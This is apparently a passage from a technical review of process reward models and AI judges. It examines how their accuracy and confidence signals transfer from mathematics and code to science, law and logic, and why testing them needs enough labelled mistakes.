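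If the reward model gave every solution the same score, the weighted vote would be a plain vote, so useless scores would produce a gain near zero. The samples are small, and the gain amounts to about seven questions in mathematics and half a question in law.

Training on more fields can fix part of this failure. Zeng and colleagues trained their own reward model, VersaPRM, on 84,000 solutions from all 14 fields, with step labels from an AI judge, and it beat the majority vote in law by 7.9%. They also compared training on mathematics alone with training on the same amount of data from every field. The mixed data gave better results outside mathematics and slightly better results within it. In their check of 90 solutions, only about 75% of the labels were correct, so even noisy labels from the right field can help a good deal.

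*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests error-finding directly. Trained annotators marked the first wrong step in 3,595 solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logic. Scores are F1, as on ProcessBench.

| Judge | ProcessBench (mathematics) | Science and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM (8 billion) | 51.5 | 34.1 |
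| GPT-5.5, without extended reasoning | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, without extended reasoning | 83.4 | 63.8 |

The large Qwen reward model lost 41 points. Gemini, which has no special training as a mathematics judge, lost 20, so narrow training can't be the whole cause. Solution length is probably another cause. The new solutions average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 on ProcessBench, so small error rates on single steps add up more. For reward models with numerical scores, Sun and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each field. One of these models still fell from 77.8 to 28.7, so a misplaced cutoff doesn't explain the drop for at least that model.

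The types of missed error matter more for confidence. The four best process reward models missed 67% of the errors that came from false background knowledge and 55% of the calculation errors. The four best general models missed 29% and 36%, respectively. Calculation errors are the main errors in mathematics benchmarks. A reward model can redo a calculation and find a conflict, but it will find no conflict in a false claim about enzymes if it never learned that the claim is false. Its uncertainty will probably be least useful on the errors it misses most, though Sun and colleagues measured verdicts, not confidence.

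Reward models trained on mathematics don't transfer reliably even within mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found that process reward models from 2024 typically failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. Transfer to code is no easier. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) describes using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to steer a model writing Python, because no suitable reward model for steps of code was available. Accuracy fell in both experiments when the system chose its final program by confidence.

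Conclusions about which kind of reward model is best may not transfer either. Lee and colleagues trained process and outcome reward models in the same way, first on mathematics and then on MMLU-Pro. On mathematics, process models beat outcome models when both gave their scores directly, as others had found, but among models that write a critique before the verdict, the outcome version was usually slightly ahead. Across the 14 fields of MMLU-Pro, process models had no advantage in either form, and the outcome model that writes a critique performed best overall. A mismatch between training and test domains can't explain this, since each model was tested on the kind of material it was trained on. Lee and colleagues attribute it to noisy step labels and long solutions, in which a generator often makes an error and later recovers. A process reward model that stops at the first error rejects such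 a solution even if the answer is right.

### Too few mistakes to study

Even within mathematics, uncertainty is becoming harder to test, because the test needs wrong answers and models are giving fewer of them. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards, solves 96% of the easiest MATH500 problems in Agnihotri and Kapoor's tests before any extra training. The models trained in *Confidence Before Answering* get about 93% on GSM8K. Leading models are far stronger and get few problems wrong on either set, so a judge that accepted all their answers would nearly always be correct.

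Suppose that a judge's uncertainty really does help find its mistakes, with a true type 2 AUROC of 0.75, and a tester measures it on 1,000 independent items. The usual formula for the standard error gives these margins:

| Judge's accuracy | Mistakes in 1,000 items | 95% margin on the AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | ±0.04 |
| 95% | 50 | ±0.08 |
| 98% | 20 | ±0.12 |
| 99.5% | 5 | ±0.25 |

At 98% accuracy, the measured value could easily be 0.63 or 0.87, which would lead to opposite decisions about whether to rely on the signal. The 980 correct verdicts hardly help, because the margin of error depends almost entirely on the 20 mistakes. Getting the margin back to ±0.04 takes about 200 mistakes, or 10,000 items.

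Wrong labels make this worse, especially for accurate judges. If 1% of the labels were wrong at random, the measured AUROC of the 98%-accurate judge would average about 0.67 instead of 0.75.

A tester can get more mistakes by using a weaker generator, but those mistakes are easier to spot than a strong generator's. In Zhang's experiment, strong judges easily spotted wrong programs written by small models but did little better than guessing on those written by strong models. A confidence signal tested on a weak generator's mistakes may therefore fail on a strong generator's.

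Harder problems produce the right kind of mistakes, but their labels are less reliable. The FrontierMath review found errors in 42% of problems, and on university proofs two experts often named different steps as the first wrong one. Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of their solutions, including those where annotators still disagreed about the first wrong step after two rounds of discussion. A good judge would presumably be unsure about the disputed solutions too.

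### What a pass and a failure are worth

One common view is that failure on mathematics or code is informative, while success is only a minimum requirement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the point about success, warning that success in one verifiable domain does not guarantee transfer to another. Bayes' rule explains the asymmetry. Suppose a confidence signal has a 50% chance of working in law. Suppose also that 90% of the signals that work in law pass a mathematics test, as do 60% of those that don't, because the test is easier. A pass then raises the chance to 60%, and a failure lowers it to 20%.

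A confidence method that claims to be general should work on mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. If the spread of an ensemble isn't wider on wrong answers there, there is little reason to expect it to be wider where correctness is less clear. But mathematics isn't always the easier case. When the FuturixAI judge gave a score above 0.9, it was right 94% of the time on MMLU-Pro and 87% on MATH. Preference-trained reward models that do badly at picking correct solutions may still be good judges of tone. A failure on mathematics can mean that the judge is bad at mathematics, in which case it is weak evidence about the confidence method.

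Reward models have to judge answers to some questions that could never appear in a checkable test. A person who asks how to tell a parent about a terminal diagnosis needs an answer that is honest and kind, and thoughtful people balance the two differently. Nobody should write an answer key for that question, because it would make one group's priorities the standard for everyone. A reward model that is 98% sure which of two decent answers is better is overconfident, and training on mathematics encourages this fault because an ideal judge of mathematics is always sure. On such questions the model should stay unsure however many labels it learns from, and its judgment should depend on who is asking.

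The opposing view is that mathematics and code are the only domains with enough ground truth to develop confidence methods at all. Labelling costs support this view. Sun and colleagues paid annotators 2 dollars for about ten minutes' work on each solution, with three annotators per solution. At that rate, labelling the 10,000 items needed for a 98%-accurate judge would take 5,000 hours and 60,000 dollars, before discards. Lawyers and doctors charge far more. The training data for BetaPRM required sampling 16 continuations from each of three million partial solutions, which is possible only where a program can mark the results. Researchers would not have found the overestimates in step scores, or learned how to reduce them, by collecting ratings of essays.

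Some answers outside mathematics and code can also be checked. IFEval has a program to check its answers, and legal and medical examinations have answer keys. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) generates planning puzzles, such as moving stacked blocks into a target order, and uses a planning program to grade every possible move. This produced nearly a million step labels without human annotators or sampled continuations. The labels also distinguish illegal moves from legal ones that lead to a dead end, which sampled continuations can't do. A reward model trained on both this material and mathematics scored 28.8 on the science and logic problems in Sun and colleagues' comparison, against 26.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. That is a small gain, and planning puzzles are very different from legal analysis.

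A developer can practically try fifty confidence methods on mathematics and code and discard forty-five. The remaining five then need a much smaller test in the domain where they will be used. For example, a judge that is 80% accurate on 200 labelled legal answers makes about 40 mistakes, which gives a margin of error of ±0.09 on an AUROC of 0.75. That is too wide to rank the five methods, but narrow enough to tell a useful signal from guessing.
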